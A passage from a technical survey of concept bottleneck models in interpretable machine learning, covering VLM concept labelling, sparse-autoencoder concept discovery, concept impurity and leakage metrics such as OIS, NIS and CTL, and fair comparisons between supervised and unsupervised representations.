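*Concepts Worth Having* also tests a hybrid that combines a VLM's features with a small number of human labels. For each concept, a Gaussian process predicts the label of a new image from labelled images with similar features. The influence of a labelled image falls with its distance d according to

α² exp(−d² / 2ρ²)

where α and ρ are fitted to the data. If both equal 1, a labelled photo at distance 1 has a weight of 0.61 and one at distance 3 has a weight of 0.01. The prediction becomes less certain when no labelled image is close, so the method can ask a person about the concepts it is least sure of.

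The table shows concept AUC. In the skin dataset, the seven concepts are types of lesion.

| Model | Images with human concept labels | 3D Shapes | CelebA | CUB | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | None | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Label-free CBM | None | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| VLG-CBM | None | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Standard CBM | 340 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
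| Hybrid with CLIP features | 340 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Standard CBM | All | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Even a standard CBM with 340 labelled images learned better concepts than the VLM-based models on every dataset except CUB. The hybrid came closer to full human labelling and improved on CLIP's own scores using the same CLIP features. Those features therefore contain information about the concepts that comparing images with phrases does not fully extract. The Gaussian process is not always necessary, since a simple linear probe on features from another image model, DINOv3, did as well or better on CelebA and the skin images.

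### Whether stronger models have closed the gap

The hybrid study used the same three VLM-based methods as in 2025, so it doesn't show what a better labeller could do. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, a much stronger labeller, against human labels for 293 CUB concepts, with 25 images per concept.

Given only the concept's name and a grid of 25 images, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 65.9% of the time. Adding 25 example images of the concept raised this to 69.5%, and showing the test images one at a time raised it to 74.0%. De Santis and colleagues estimate that labelling ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photos for their method would cost $9,250 with single images, compared with $370 with grids.

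These figures look worse than LLaVA's 92% precision on CUB, but the tests differ. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with the original crowdworkers' labels, which contain many errors, so GPT-4.1 may have been right in some of the disagreements. The results therefore don't show whether the gap has closed or how much of it remains. Newer models have also overtaken GPT-4.1, so its accuracy is not an upper limit for VLMs.

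Average accuracy also hides large differences between labels. In *AnchorScore* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), six multimodal models labelled photos of classroom behaviour. The models' average accuracy was over 97% on "blackboard-writing" but only 12% on "answer". CLIP's accuracy on each class predicted which classes the larger models would label less accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and of 0.82 on a second dataset of human actions. These labels are activities, not visual attributes, but the same check could help decide which concepts to give to human annotators. It needs only a small labelled sample and a run of CLIP.

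### Why meaningless phrases can classify well

A long list of phrases can make a bottleneck accurate even if none of the phrases describes the images. Suppose CLIP represented each image with only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and an ordinary classifier computed a class score of 2z₁ − z₂. A bottleneck instead receives the scores for two irrelevant phrases:

- "pizza": p = z₁ + z₂
- "violin": v = z₁ − z₂

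For a photo with z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, the phrase scores are p = 4 and v = 2. The ordinary classifier gives 5, and so does 0.5p + 1.5v. The same weights work for every photo, because the two phrase scores together determine z₁ and z₂. The bottleneck can therefore match the ordinary classifier exactly, although pizza and violins have nothing to do with birds.

The same holds for real features, which have more dimensions. If the features contain n numbers and the phrases point in n independent directions, a linear classifier can undo the projection onto phrases and learn anything it could have learned from the features directly. LaBo's list for CUB has over 2,000 phrases, while the CLIP features in the 2025 comparison contain only 768 numbers. Earlier studies cited by De Santis and colleagues found that about n/2 concepts can be enough in practice. A longer list is also more likely to include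 relevant phrases, so we can't tell from an accuracy gain alone which effect caused it.

Limiting the number of concepts behind each prediction makes the projection harder to undo. De Santis and colleagues count the concepts needed, on average, to account for 95% of the total contribution to a class score. If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the count is three, because the largest three contribute 9.5 out of 10.

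They then replaced every concept name with a random phrase, such as "bird pizza", before labelling the images. VLG-CBM still nearly matched an ordinary classifier on CUB with a count of only about 1.5. The class shortcut explains this result, because if the detector can mark "bird pizza" as present only in photos of one species, learning that concept is almost the same as learning the species. When the researchers instead searched for every phrase in every image, accuracy fell sharply for both random phrases and real ones.

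*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes another remedy, a non-linear layer between the concept scores and the classifier. The layer prevents the two linear steps from merging into one and is meant to make accuracy depend on how relevant the concepts are.

### Finding the units first

Discover-then-Name, a 2024 method by Rao and colleagues, trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features and uses its units as the bottleneck. It names each unit after the word whose CLIP vector is closest to the unit's direction. Because it names the units after training the autoencoder, the user can't choose the vocabulary in advance. The closest word can also describe the unit poorly. In an example from De Santis and colleagues, the method misidentified a great grey shrike, and the five main concepts were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea".

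De Santis and colleagues' own method, M-CBM, starts from the classifier that the user wants to explain:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's features and discard units that are rarely active and barely affect its predictions.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a unit and ten that don't, and ask for a short description that is not a class name. Merge descriptions that mean nearly the same thing.
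3. Have GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images for each description, half of them images that activate the unit.
4. Train a new concept layer on these labels, and then a classifier that uses few concepts.

The third step treats the name as a hypothesis and takes the final concept score from images that GPT-4.1 judged to fit the description, rather than from the original unit. A wrong name therefore does not stay attached to that unit, but the new score may no longer match the pattern that the original classifier used.

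The table compares accuracy when about five concepts account for each class score. In this comparison, VLG-CBM searches every image for every phrase, which was too compute-intensive for ImageNet.

| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 69.1% | 64.6% | Not tested |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
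| Discover-then-Name (better of two versions) | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

Discover-then-Name had to use CLIP as its backbone, which accounts for some of its deficit. The limit of five concepts also hurts it most. It averaged 66.2% on CUB and 70.0% on ImageNet over limits from 5 to 30 concepts.

M-CBM's concept AUC on CUB was 0.90, compared with 0.62 for VLG-CBM, but each method's own labeller supplied the test labels. A high score therefore shows only that a network can learn the labels, which may be wrong. When an open model, InternVL3.5, replaced GPT-4.1, the concept AUC fell to 0.74, while accuracy on CUB fell by only 2.3 points. Random phrases also gave about the same accuracy as M-CBM's real concepts once ten or more concepts contributed to a prediction, so M-CBM's accuracy is evidence for its concepts only when few of them contribute.

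The same caution applies to the method in *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026). The method uses a multimodal model to describe sparse autoencoder units, selects a set of independent descriptions, and rebuilds each image's CLIP features as a weighted sum of the descriptions' text vectors. Its average accuracy over 11 datasets was 87.0%, compared with 85.7% for LaBo and 87.4% for a linear classifier on the original features. Without training on the task, it matched CLIP's accuracy to within 0.3 points on every dataset. The weighted sums evidently preserve almost everything CLIP uses to classify, so their accuracy alone is weak evidence that the descriptions are right.

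*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks names more directly. GPT-4o received a concept's name, the images that activated the concept most and a random set of images, without being told which set was which. Across 60 CUB concepts, it judged that the name matched 66.7% of the top images and 30.8% of the random ones. GPT-4o's judgments suggest that the names were informative but often wrong. A unit could also pass this check by responding to something that often occurs with the named concept.

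Names are easier to check when there are fewer of them. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large sparse autoencoder and builds a bottleneck from only the units that a task needs. An ordinary classifier on the same features acts as a teacher. In each round, the method finds the images on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, looks for regions that the teacher uses but the bottleneck doesn't, and adds the unit that best explains the remaining difference.

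The final training step repeatedly hides all units after a random point in the order of selection, so the classifier learns to work with any number of them. It can then stop adding units once its confidence is high enough. In one example, the classifier identified a gorilla with 90% confidence from two concepts, but needed 14 to identify a polar bear with 95% confidence.

Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 points less accurate than its teacher. Adding units at random required 231 concepts and left a gap of 2.1 points. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, AnyBottle reached 90.4% accuracy with about 94 concepts, matching a linear classifier that used more than 31,000. The units it selected were also easier to describe. In the standard test of unit descriptions, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.47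 for these units and 0.33 for the full set.

Having so few units makes it practical for Stammer and colleagues to name them with an automated agent, which edits images, for example by changing a colour, and observes whether a unit still responds. They recommend that a person check the names, and they leave testing the agent's accuracy to future work. AnyBottle also selects units for agreement with the teacher, not for correctness. If the teacher identifies macaws by the foliage behind them, AnyBottle will select a unit for foliage, and a user could notice the problem if that unit were named accurately.

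## Measuring whether each learned concept carries only its own meaning

Suppose a bottleneck model gives every red-winged bird a "red wing" score of 0.99 if its beak is curved and 0.96 if it is not, and scores every other bird as "absent". Concept accuracy is perfect because both scores count as "present", and AUC is perfect because every red-winged bird scores above every other bird. But the difference between 0.99 and 0.96 depends on beak shape, and the label predictor can learn to use it.

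Trained networks show the same problem. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) compares two soft bottlenecks trained on 3D Shapes with different weights on the concept loss, λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Both predicted the concepts and the task labels with 100% accuracy. With every predicted concept replaced by its true label, the λ = 0.1 model was as accurate as a label predictor trained on true concept labels, while the λ = 0.01 model was 67 percentage points less accurate. Its label predictor had relied on information in the predicted concept scores that the true labels do not contain.

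### The purity matrix and the oracle impurity score

A concept representation is pure if it predicts other concepts no better than the true label of its own concept would. *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) measures this by training a small neural network, for every pair of concepts i and j, to predict the true label of j from the learned representation of i. The test AUCs of these networks form the purity matrix. Its diagonal shows how well each representation predicts its own concept, and the other entries show how well it predicts the other concepts.

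They build a second matrix in the same way from the true labels. If red-winged birds in the data usually have curved beaks, the true "red wing" label already predicts beak shape better than chance, so a learned "red wing" score that predicts beak shape equally well is not impure.

The oracle impurity score (OIS) is the distance between the two matrices:

OIS = (2 / k) × ‖learned matrix − true-label matrix‖

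Here k is the number of concepts, and the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An AUC normally lies between 0.5 and 1, so entries differ by at most 0.5, and the factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The following made-up AUCs come from a collection in which red wings and curved beaks are independent.

| Predicting from | AUC for "red wing" | AUC for "curved beak" |
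|---|---|---|
| True "red wing" label | 1 | 0.5 |
| True "curved beak" label | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learned "red wing" score | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Learned "curved beak" score | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The differences are −0.05 and 0.30 for the "red wing" score, and 0.05 and −0.10 for the "curved beak" score. Their squares add up to 0.105, and the square root of that is 0.324. Since 2/k equals 1, the OIS is about 0.32.

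Most of this comes from the 0.30, the beak information in the "red wing" score. But ordinary mistakes also raise the OIS. Even if neither score contained any information about the other concept, the two diagonal errors alone would give 0.11, so the full matrix is more informative than the single number.

### Information spread over several scores

The OIS tests each representation separately, so it can miss information that is spread across several. Suppose that when a bird has both a red wing and a forked tail, the score for each concept is either 0.96 or 0.99, and the beak is curved exactly when the two scores match. Neither score alone is enough to tell whether the beak is curved, but the two together are.

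Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' niche impurity score (NIS) covers such cases:

1. Train a small network to predict the concepts from all the learned representations together.
2. For each concept, find the representations whose correlation with its true label exceeds a threshold. They form the concept's niche.
3. Mask the niche and measure how well the network predicts the concept from the remaining representations, again as an AUC.
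4. Average the result over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1.

In the example, neither the wing score nor the tail score correlates with the beak label, so both are outside the beak's niche. The network can still predict the beak label from these scores, which raises the NIS. An NIS near 0.5 means no group of representations predicts any concept.

However, pure representations can score well above 0.5. Correlated concepts raise the NIS because it does not subtract how well the true labels predict one another. At the highest thresholds, a concept's own score may also fall outside its niche.

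### A test with known impurities

To check these measures, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues constructed two sets of concept scores by hand for 3,000 samples of five mildly correlated yes-or-no concepts. In the pure set, a present concept received a random score between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one between 0 and 0.05. In the impure set, they divided both ranges into 16 slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts, and drew the score from the matching slot. Both sets have perfect concept accuracy, but any one impure score reveals all five concepts.

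They also calculated several standard disentanglement scores, including the mutual information gap (MIG) and the disentanglement part of a measure called DCI.

| Measure | Pure set | Impure set | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity | 4.7% | 22.6% | Lower |
| Niche impurity | 66.3% | 72.4% | Lower |
| MIG | 99.9% | 99.9% | Higher |
| DCI disentanglement | 100.0% | 99.5% | Higher |

Both impurity scores rose clearly, while the disentanglement scores barely moved. Two others in the test, SAP and R⁴, were also nearly unchanged.

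The OIS still greatly underestimated the problem. With these correlations, one true label predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58. The impure scores contain enough information to predict every label with an AUC of 1, which would give an OIS of about 75%. The small networks recovered only part of that information, probably because each slot is just 0.003 wide. A low OIS is therefore weak evidence of purity if the extra information is hard to extract.

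### Why MIG and DCI missed it

The mutual information gap (MIG) starts from the mutual information between every unit and every true factor. For each factor, it subtracts the second-highest value from the highest and divides the difference by the factor's entropy, the number of bits needed to specify the factor. The score is the average over factors. A high score means that each factor is concentrated in one unit.

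*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) points out that MIG does not check whether a unit encodes more than one factor. If one unit encodes both wing colour and beak shape and a second unit encodes nothing, the gap for each factor is at its maximum and MIG is 1. MIG can also be too harsh. It drops to 0 when two units each store a copy of the same factor, even though neither encodes anything else.

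In the hand-built test, MIG failed for another reason. Every impure score determines every concept, so the true gaps are 0. The 99.9% must come from how mutual information is estimated. Common implementations sort values into bins, and Carbonneau and colleagues warn that the result depends on bin width. With 20 equal bins between 0 and 1, for example, every score from 0.95 to 1 falls into the same bin, which erases the hidden code.

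DCI trains a model to predict each factor from all the units and then examines how much the model relies on each unit. If a unit's importance is split over M factors in proportions p₁ to p_M, its disentanglement is

D = 1 + Σ pᵢ log_M pᵢ

A unit's score D is 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. If a unit's importance is split 90% to 10% between two factors, D is 0.53. The full score averages D over the units, giving more weight to important ones.

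DCI hardly changed, probably because it depends on which scores the predictor uses. A model can predict beak shape from the "curved beak" score with a single cutoff at 0.5. It does not need the tiny differences between "red wing" scores that carry the same information, so the importance weights do not show that the information is there.

These scores were designed for independent factors, each represented by a single number, so they also fit poorly with correlated concepts or concept vectors. The scores often disagree with one another, too. When Carbonneau and colleagues ranked 36 versions of a β-VAE by different disentanglement scores, many of the rankings agreed only weakly, and some were negatively correlated.

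### Impurity in trained models

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues next trained two identical bottlenecks on dSprites. In one model's training images, the background colour matched the class 75% of the time. On clean test images, both models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the one trained with coloured backgrounds was much worse at predicting the class. The class depends only on the concepts, so a label predictor that used only their meanings would not have failed this way.

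Both impurity scores were higher for that model, which supports the researchers' explanation that its concept scores also encoded the background colour. The impurity scores reflect this indirectly. The colour indicates the class, and the class depends on all the concepts, so a concept score that encodes the colour also carries information about other concepts.

Another experiment compared a bottleneck that passes on probabilities with one that passes on unbounded scores. The two models had similar accuracy on clean dSprites images. Replacing randomly chosen concepts with their true values made the probability model more accurate and the score model much less accurate. The score model also had higher impurity on both measures.

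The two models needed different replacement values, which could have caused the difference. The researchers therefore compared two models with unbounded scores and label predictors of different sizes. Corrections again reduced the accuracy of the model with higher impurity, which here had the smaller label predictor. These comparisons cover only a few models on simple images, so they show that impurity can predict harmful corrections, but not how often it does.

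### Measuring leakage in bits

Purity concerns only other concepts, but a score can also contain extra information about the task label. Parisini and colleagues measure this with the concepts-task leakage score (CTL), which *CBM-Bench* calls concept-to-label leakage. For one concept it is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

I(ĉ; y) is the mutual information between the predicted concept and the label, I(c; y) is the same quantity for the true concept, and H(y) is the label's entropy. A model's score is the average over its concepts.

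Take four equally common birds:

| Species | True "red wing" label | Learned "red wing" score |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet macaw | Present | 0.99 |
| Red-winged blackbird | Present | 0.96 |
| Hyacinth macaw | Absent | 0.02 |
| Sparrow | Absent | 0.02 |

Identifying one of four species takes 2 bits. The true label narrows the four species to two, which provides 1 bit. The learned score identifies the scarlet macaw and the blackbird but does not distinguish the other two, so it provides 1.5 bits on average. The score's CTL is (1.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.25.

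The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

ICL = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

In the example, the two macaws have curved beaks, so the true wing and beak labels are independent. Suppose the beak score is correct for every bird. The beak's shape can be inferred from the wing score for the scarlet macaw and the blackbird but not for the other two birds, so the two scores share 0.5 bits of information. The entropies of the wing and beak scores are 1.5 bits and 1 bit, so the ICL is 0.5 / √(1.5 × 1), or about 0.41.

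For hard bottlenecks, Parisini and colleagues found that CTL and ICL were close to zero on every dataset they reported. The OIS was not, and for some hard models it was similar to that of soft models with substantial leakage. The diagonal of the purity matrix may explain part of this, since a hard model that mispredicts a concept has a different diagonal from the true-label matrix even if it leaks nothing. The OIS also varied a lot between calculations for the same model, because each calculation trains new networks.

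They then tested which measure best predicted how much accuracy a model loses when true concepts replace its predicted ones. Across eight datasets and settings, the correlation with this drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, and from −0.06 to 0.82 for the OIS. On CUB, the correlations were 0.72, 0.67 and 0.44, respectively.

CTL can also miss a wrongly learned concept, because it compares only amounts of information. If the "red wing" score above actually tracked curved beaks, it would provide 1 bit about the species, as much as the true "red wing" label, so its CTL would be 0 even though it represents the wrong concept. CTL is therefore informative only alongside concept accuracy.

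Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure the label information that the predicted concepts add once all the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The two terms are estimated by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. In nearly all settings on artificial data with 30 levels of leakage, the estimate fell as leakage decreased, and boosted decision trees gave the most reliable results. Some estimates on small datasets were negative, although the true quantity cannot be negative.

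The two approaches can give different results for the same model. In the four-species example, the true wing and beak labels together identify every species, so the predicted concepts cannot add information about the species and the conditional measure is 0. CTL still detects that the "red wing" score contains information beyond whether the wing is red. The same applies to CUB with 112 species-level concepts, where each species has its own combination of labels. The conditional measure therefore suits incomplete concept sets, while CTL can test individual scores in both incomplete and complete sets.

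### Accuracy the concepts cannot explain

PartImageNet allows a simpler check because it has far too few part labels to identify its classes. The table compares the accuracy achievable with those labels to the accuracy of the six bottlenecks that Alshami and colleagues tested.

| Model | Classes identified correctly | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier given the true concepts | About 12% | Not applicable |
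| Three hard bottlenecks | 9% to 10% | 98% |
| Standard soft bottleneck | 71% | 99% |
| Minimal bottleneck | 72% | 98% |
| Concept embedding model | 75% | 98% |
| Ordinary network | 77% | Not applicable |

Concept accuracy is almost the same for all the bottlenecks, so it does not show the gap between hard and soft models. Some of the extra information in the soft scores may be harmless detail, such as how much of a wheel is visible, but the presence or absence of a part still cannot account for it.

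CTL showed the same pattern. Hard models had almost no leakage on the three datasets compared, while soft models had more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. Hard models also did better on the benchmark's own purity score, which measures how much better each true concept agrees with its best-matching predicted concept than with the second-best.

Even a small average CTL can be important. If 40 scores each leak 1/40 of the information needed to identify the class, and the leaked information does not overlap, the scores together can determine the class completely even though the average CTL is only 0.025.

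Rounding also does not always remove all leakage. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found weaker leakage in hard bottlenecks. This leakage may come from the pattern of the model's mistakes. If a model mislabels red wings as "absent" for only one species, that label helps identify the species.

### A low score for the wrong reason

Skirzyński and colleagues calculated CTL and ICL for four designs trained on their robot images, using the concept list with missing foot shapes.

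| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based bottleneck scores best by far, but its low leakage does not show that the concepts explain its decisions. Until a user corrects a concept, the model predicts the label from an encoding of the image rather than from its concept scores, so those scores need not contain extra label information. The figures come from a single training run, but the design accounts for the low leakage.

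The same caution applies to any model with a side channel, because a leakage score is meaningful only if it covers every input to the label predictor. For example, if a bottleneck has 22 named units and 500 unnamed ones, calculating CTL for only the named units leaves out everything the unnamed ones contribute.

Parisini and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy after concept values are corrected as a sure sign of leakage in ordinary bottlenecks, but they warn that a model can leak without such a drop. In concept embedding models, more leakage can even accompany better responses to corrections.

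### Is leakage a fault?

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the case against leakage with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept records this. The model may therefore learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour grade score. A doctor who reads that score cannot tell that spread determined the recommendation. If the doctor corrects the grade, the treatment may change only because the correction erased the information about spread.

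Skirzyński and colleagues found large losses of this kind on photos of 25 CUB species. Correcting every concept lowered the accuracy of a label-free bottleneck from 84.8% to 44.5%, but raised the accuracy of a bottleneck trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. This result also comes from a single run, but it fits their robot experiments, in which replacing a model's scores with its own rounded answers caused similar losses.

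In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that leakage does not have to cause this harm and that models with incomplete concept sets need some leakage. In the paper's tests on CUB with only 22 concepts, several leaky designs responded to corrections about as well as an independently trained bottleneck, or better, while others barely responded. With all 112 concepts, every design tested responded to some extent, so the problem arises from the combination of leakage and missing concepts.

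The paper calls leakage benign if each representation can be split into a part that a correction replaces and a remainder R, and if two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: the remainder contains the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts, or I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
- Localisation: the replaceable part adds as much information about the label as the true concept would, given everything else.

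To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual training loss:

L_int = average of L_task(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

The notation C := c means true concept labels replace all predicted concepts before the label predictor f runs. In the four-species example, the "red wing" score is 0.99 for scarlet macaws and 0.96 for red-winged blackbirds. Both birds have red wings, so the replacement sets both scores to 1 and erases the difference. The model can then lower L_int below the level of guessing only by storing the distinction somewhere the replacement does not overwrite.

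A short derivation explains the link to sufficiency. If f makes the best possible use of its input, L_int equals the uncertainty about the label that remains given C and R:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can lower L_int only by raising I(Y; R | C), the information about the label that the remainder adds once C is known.

The derivation assumes localisation without proving it. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where corrections supply it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In one test, an ordinary network was trained with L_int but no concept loss, so the true concept labels entered training only as replacement values. The network still developed units that predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

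The main evidence comes from the model with 22 named units and 500 unnamed ones, which was about 26 points more accurate than the independently trained bottleneck. The paper also compared the five largest weights in each model's label predictor for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independently trained bottlenecks with different random seeds shared 4.45, while the larger model shared only 2.01 with the bottleneck when trained without L_int. Adding L_int also made other leaky designs more responsive to corrections on four more tasks. However, on the task with only 9 of 85 animal attributes, some standard bottlenecks initially became less accurate as users corrected concepts.

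These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections. They are weaker evidence that a leaky model is equally interpretable. The five largest weights may belong to named concepts while hundreds of smaller weights together have a large effect, and the 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that they do. Concept AUC does not capture this effect because it measures only the named units.

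Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a bottleneck without leakage also gives only a partial explanation when concepts are missing. The 22 concepts cannot fully determine the bird's species, but they can fully explain the model's prediction. If f receives only 22 yes-or-no values, those values determine its entire output, including its mistakes. Low accuracy is then also a sign that the concept list is too short, and leakage removes that sign. In the biopsy example, an inaccurate model would lead someone to ask what information is missing, while a leaky one could give the right recommendation with a misleading reason.

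Leaked information may also fail to make up for a missing concept on unfamiliar inputs. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot test, a concept embedding model encoded whether a robot's feet were pointy, even for foot types absent from training. A probe fitted to robots with those feet recovered this information with at least 99% accuracy, but the label predictor had learned from other foot types and made little use of it. Over four runs, the predictor's accuracy was 90% to 91% on robots with familiar feet and 71% to 83% on the rest. The researchers trained this model with random corrections, which Espinosa Zarlenga considers an approximate form of L_int, but they did not test L_int itself.

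The two sides disagree less about the named scores than about the rest of the representation. Localisation also requires that correcting the "red wing" score change only the model's information about red wings, so both sides would count it as a fault if the second decimal of that score encoded the beak's shape. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that estimating localisation directly is probably intractable for large representations and calls for better ways to measure benign leakage. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) took up the subject again in October. Until such a measure exists, a user can test a model with and without its unnamed units to find how much of its accuracy the named concepts support.

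## Comparing representations learned with and without annotations

A bottleneck trained on human labels and a sparse autoencoder trained without them usually differ in more than the labels. The bottleneck may have 112 units and the autoencoder 16,000, and they may take features from different backbones trained on different images. Researchers can attribute a difference in results to the labels only after removing most of these other differences.

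### Rules for a fair comparison

Both methods should use the same layer of the same backbone and learn from the same data. Discover-then-Name did not meet this condition in De Santis and colleagues' tests because it had to use CLIP.

A unit learned without labels has no assigned concept, so someone has to match units to concepts before calculating purity or accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues do this one pair at a time. They train a small network to predict each concept from each unit, match the pair with the highest AUC, set both aside, and repeat until every concept has a unit. Suppose three units give these AUCs:

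| Unit | "Red wing" | "Curved beak" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Unit 1 matches "red wing" because 0.95 is the highest value. It also predicts curved beaks better than the other units do, but each unit can match only one concept, so "curved beak" goes to unit 3. Without this restriction, one impure unit could represent both concepts.

The examples used to match units to concepts should not also be used to score the matches, because some units in a large dictionary will fit a small set of labels by luck. If 16,384 units switch on and off at random, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing with the "red wing" labels on all of ten photos, so about 16 of them will. Searching a dictionary of random directions in the same way shows how much of a match is luck.

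Labels used to match learned units to concepts also count as supervision. If a user needs 100 labelled photos to find the "red wing" unit, the competing probe should get the same 100 photos. The same goes for labels used to choose a layer or a dictionary size.

The comparison also depends on how many units are tested together. A probe can combine every number in a layer, while people usually read the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) one at a time. Suppose 100 photos show red wings, 60 on macaws and 40 on blackbirds, and an SAE has a unit for each kind of bird but none for red wings. The macaw unit finds 60 of the 100 photos with no false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.75. The two units together find all 100. Testing single units would measure how easily a user can read the concept, while testing all units together would measure whether the information is there at all.

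Many networks compute separate features for each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image), so a study has to combine the token scores in the same way for both methods. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how much the method of combining scores matters for linear concept vectors in a Llama model that processes images. On a set of everyday photos, the highest token score detected concepts with an F1 of 0.83, the average score with 0.67 and the last token's score with 0.36. Taking the maximum for an SAE and the last token for a probe could therefore create a large difference unrelated to labels.

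### Early comparisons on simple images

In 2021, Kazhdan and colleagues published what was, to their knowledge, the first systematic comparison between concept-based methods and disentanglement. They used reduced versions of dSprites and 3D Shapes to compare bottleneck models with weakly supervised autoencoders, which learn from pairs of images that differ in only a few concepts. Both needed labels for almost 40% of the training images before their average concept accuracy passed 60%. The bottlenecks generally needed fewer labels than the autoencoders to reach the same accuracy.

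The 40% figure from the 2021 test is now mainly of historical interest. Debole and colleagues' standard bottleneck reached a concept AUC of 0.92 on 3D Shapes with 340 labelled images. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some concepts in the 2021 test had up to 16 possible values, which makes them harder to predict than yes-or-no concepts.

A more lasting result is that training autoencoders by reconstruction favours "loud" properties, Kazhdan and colleagues' term for those that change many pixels. They tested this with two versions of dSprites that had the same concepts and the same number of values for each. The four possible positions were far apart in one version and next to each other in the other. When the positions were far apart, the autoencoder became much worse at learning shape, size and rotation, while the bottleneck was far less sensitive. The autoencoder also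 learned a colour concept more easily when its two colours were very different.

The third method extracted concepts from a trained classifier. The researchers tried three tasks that depended less and less on the exact concept values: naming the shape, telling hearts from other shapes, and applying a rule that mixed shape with size. Task accuracy stayed high, but concept accuracy fell from one task to the next.

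In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used their impurity scores to compare eight methods on dSprites, 3D Shapes and a small set of artificial numbers, with five runs of each. The image models had similar encoders, and representations from all the methods predicted the task about equally well. The table shows how pure the individual units were.

| Method | Supervision | Purity of individual units |
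|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | Labels for every concept | Highest |
| Concept whitening | Concept labels | No higher than methods without concept labels, and sometimes lower |
| Completeness-aware discovery | Task labels | Lower than some autoencoders |
| Self-explaining network | Task labels | Lower than completeness-aware discovery |
| Two weakly supervised autoencoders | Pairs of similar images | Sometimes lower than the unsupervised autoencoders |
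| VAE and β-VAE | None | Higher than some methods with more supervision |

The methods ranked in the same order whether or not the concepts were correlated. This ranking shows that concept labels don't guarantee pure units. The two labelled methods probably differ because a bottleneck's loss penalises every wrong concept score, while concept whitening only rotates its axes towards examples of each concept.

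The autoencoders' good results call for some caution. The oracle impurity score also penalises units that fail to predict their own concept. With five independent concepts, units that encode nothing would score 0.45, and units that each encode all five would score 0.89. A nearly empty unit can therefore look purer than an informative one. The weakly supervised autoencoders did better than the unsupervised ones on the niche impurity score, which measures information spread over several units, but their units were worse at predicting individual concepts. None of the eight methods was a sparse autoencoder, so the ranking provides little evidence about the large dictionaries that researchers use today.

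### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison on two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE units, so the dictionaries should have had a unit for each one. For every concept, they assembled 72 texts that expressed it and 72 that did not. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts for less than one cent per concept, so the labels came from a model. The test set also contained texts that used an ambiguous word in the wrong sense, such as a financial "bank" when the concept was a river bank.

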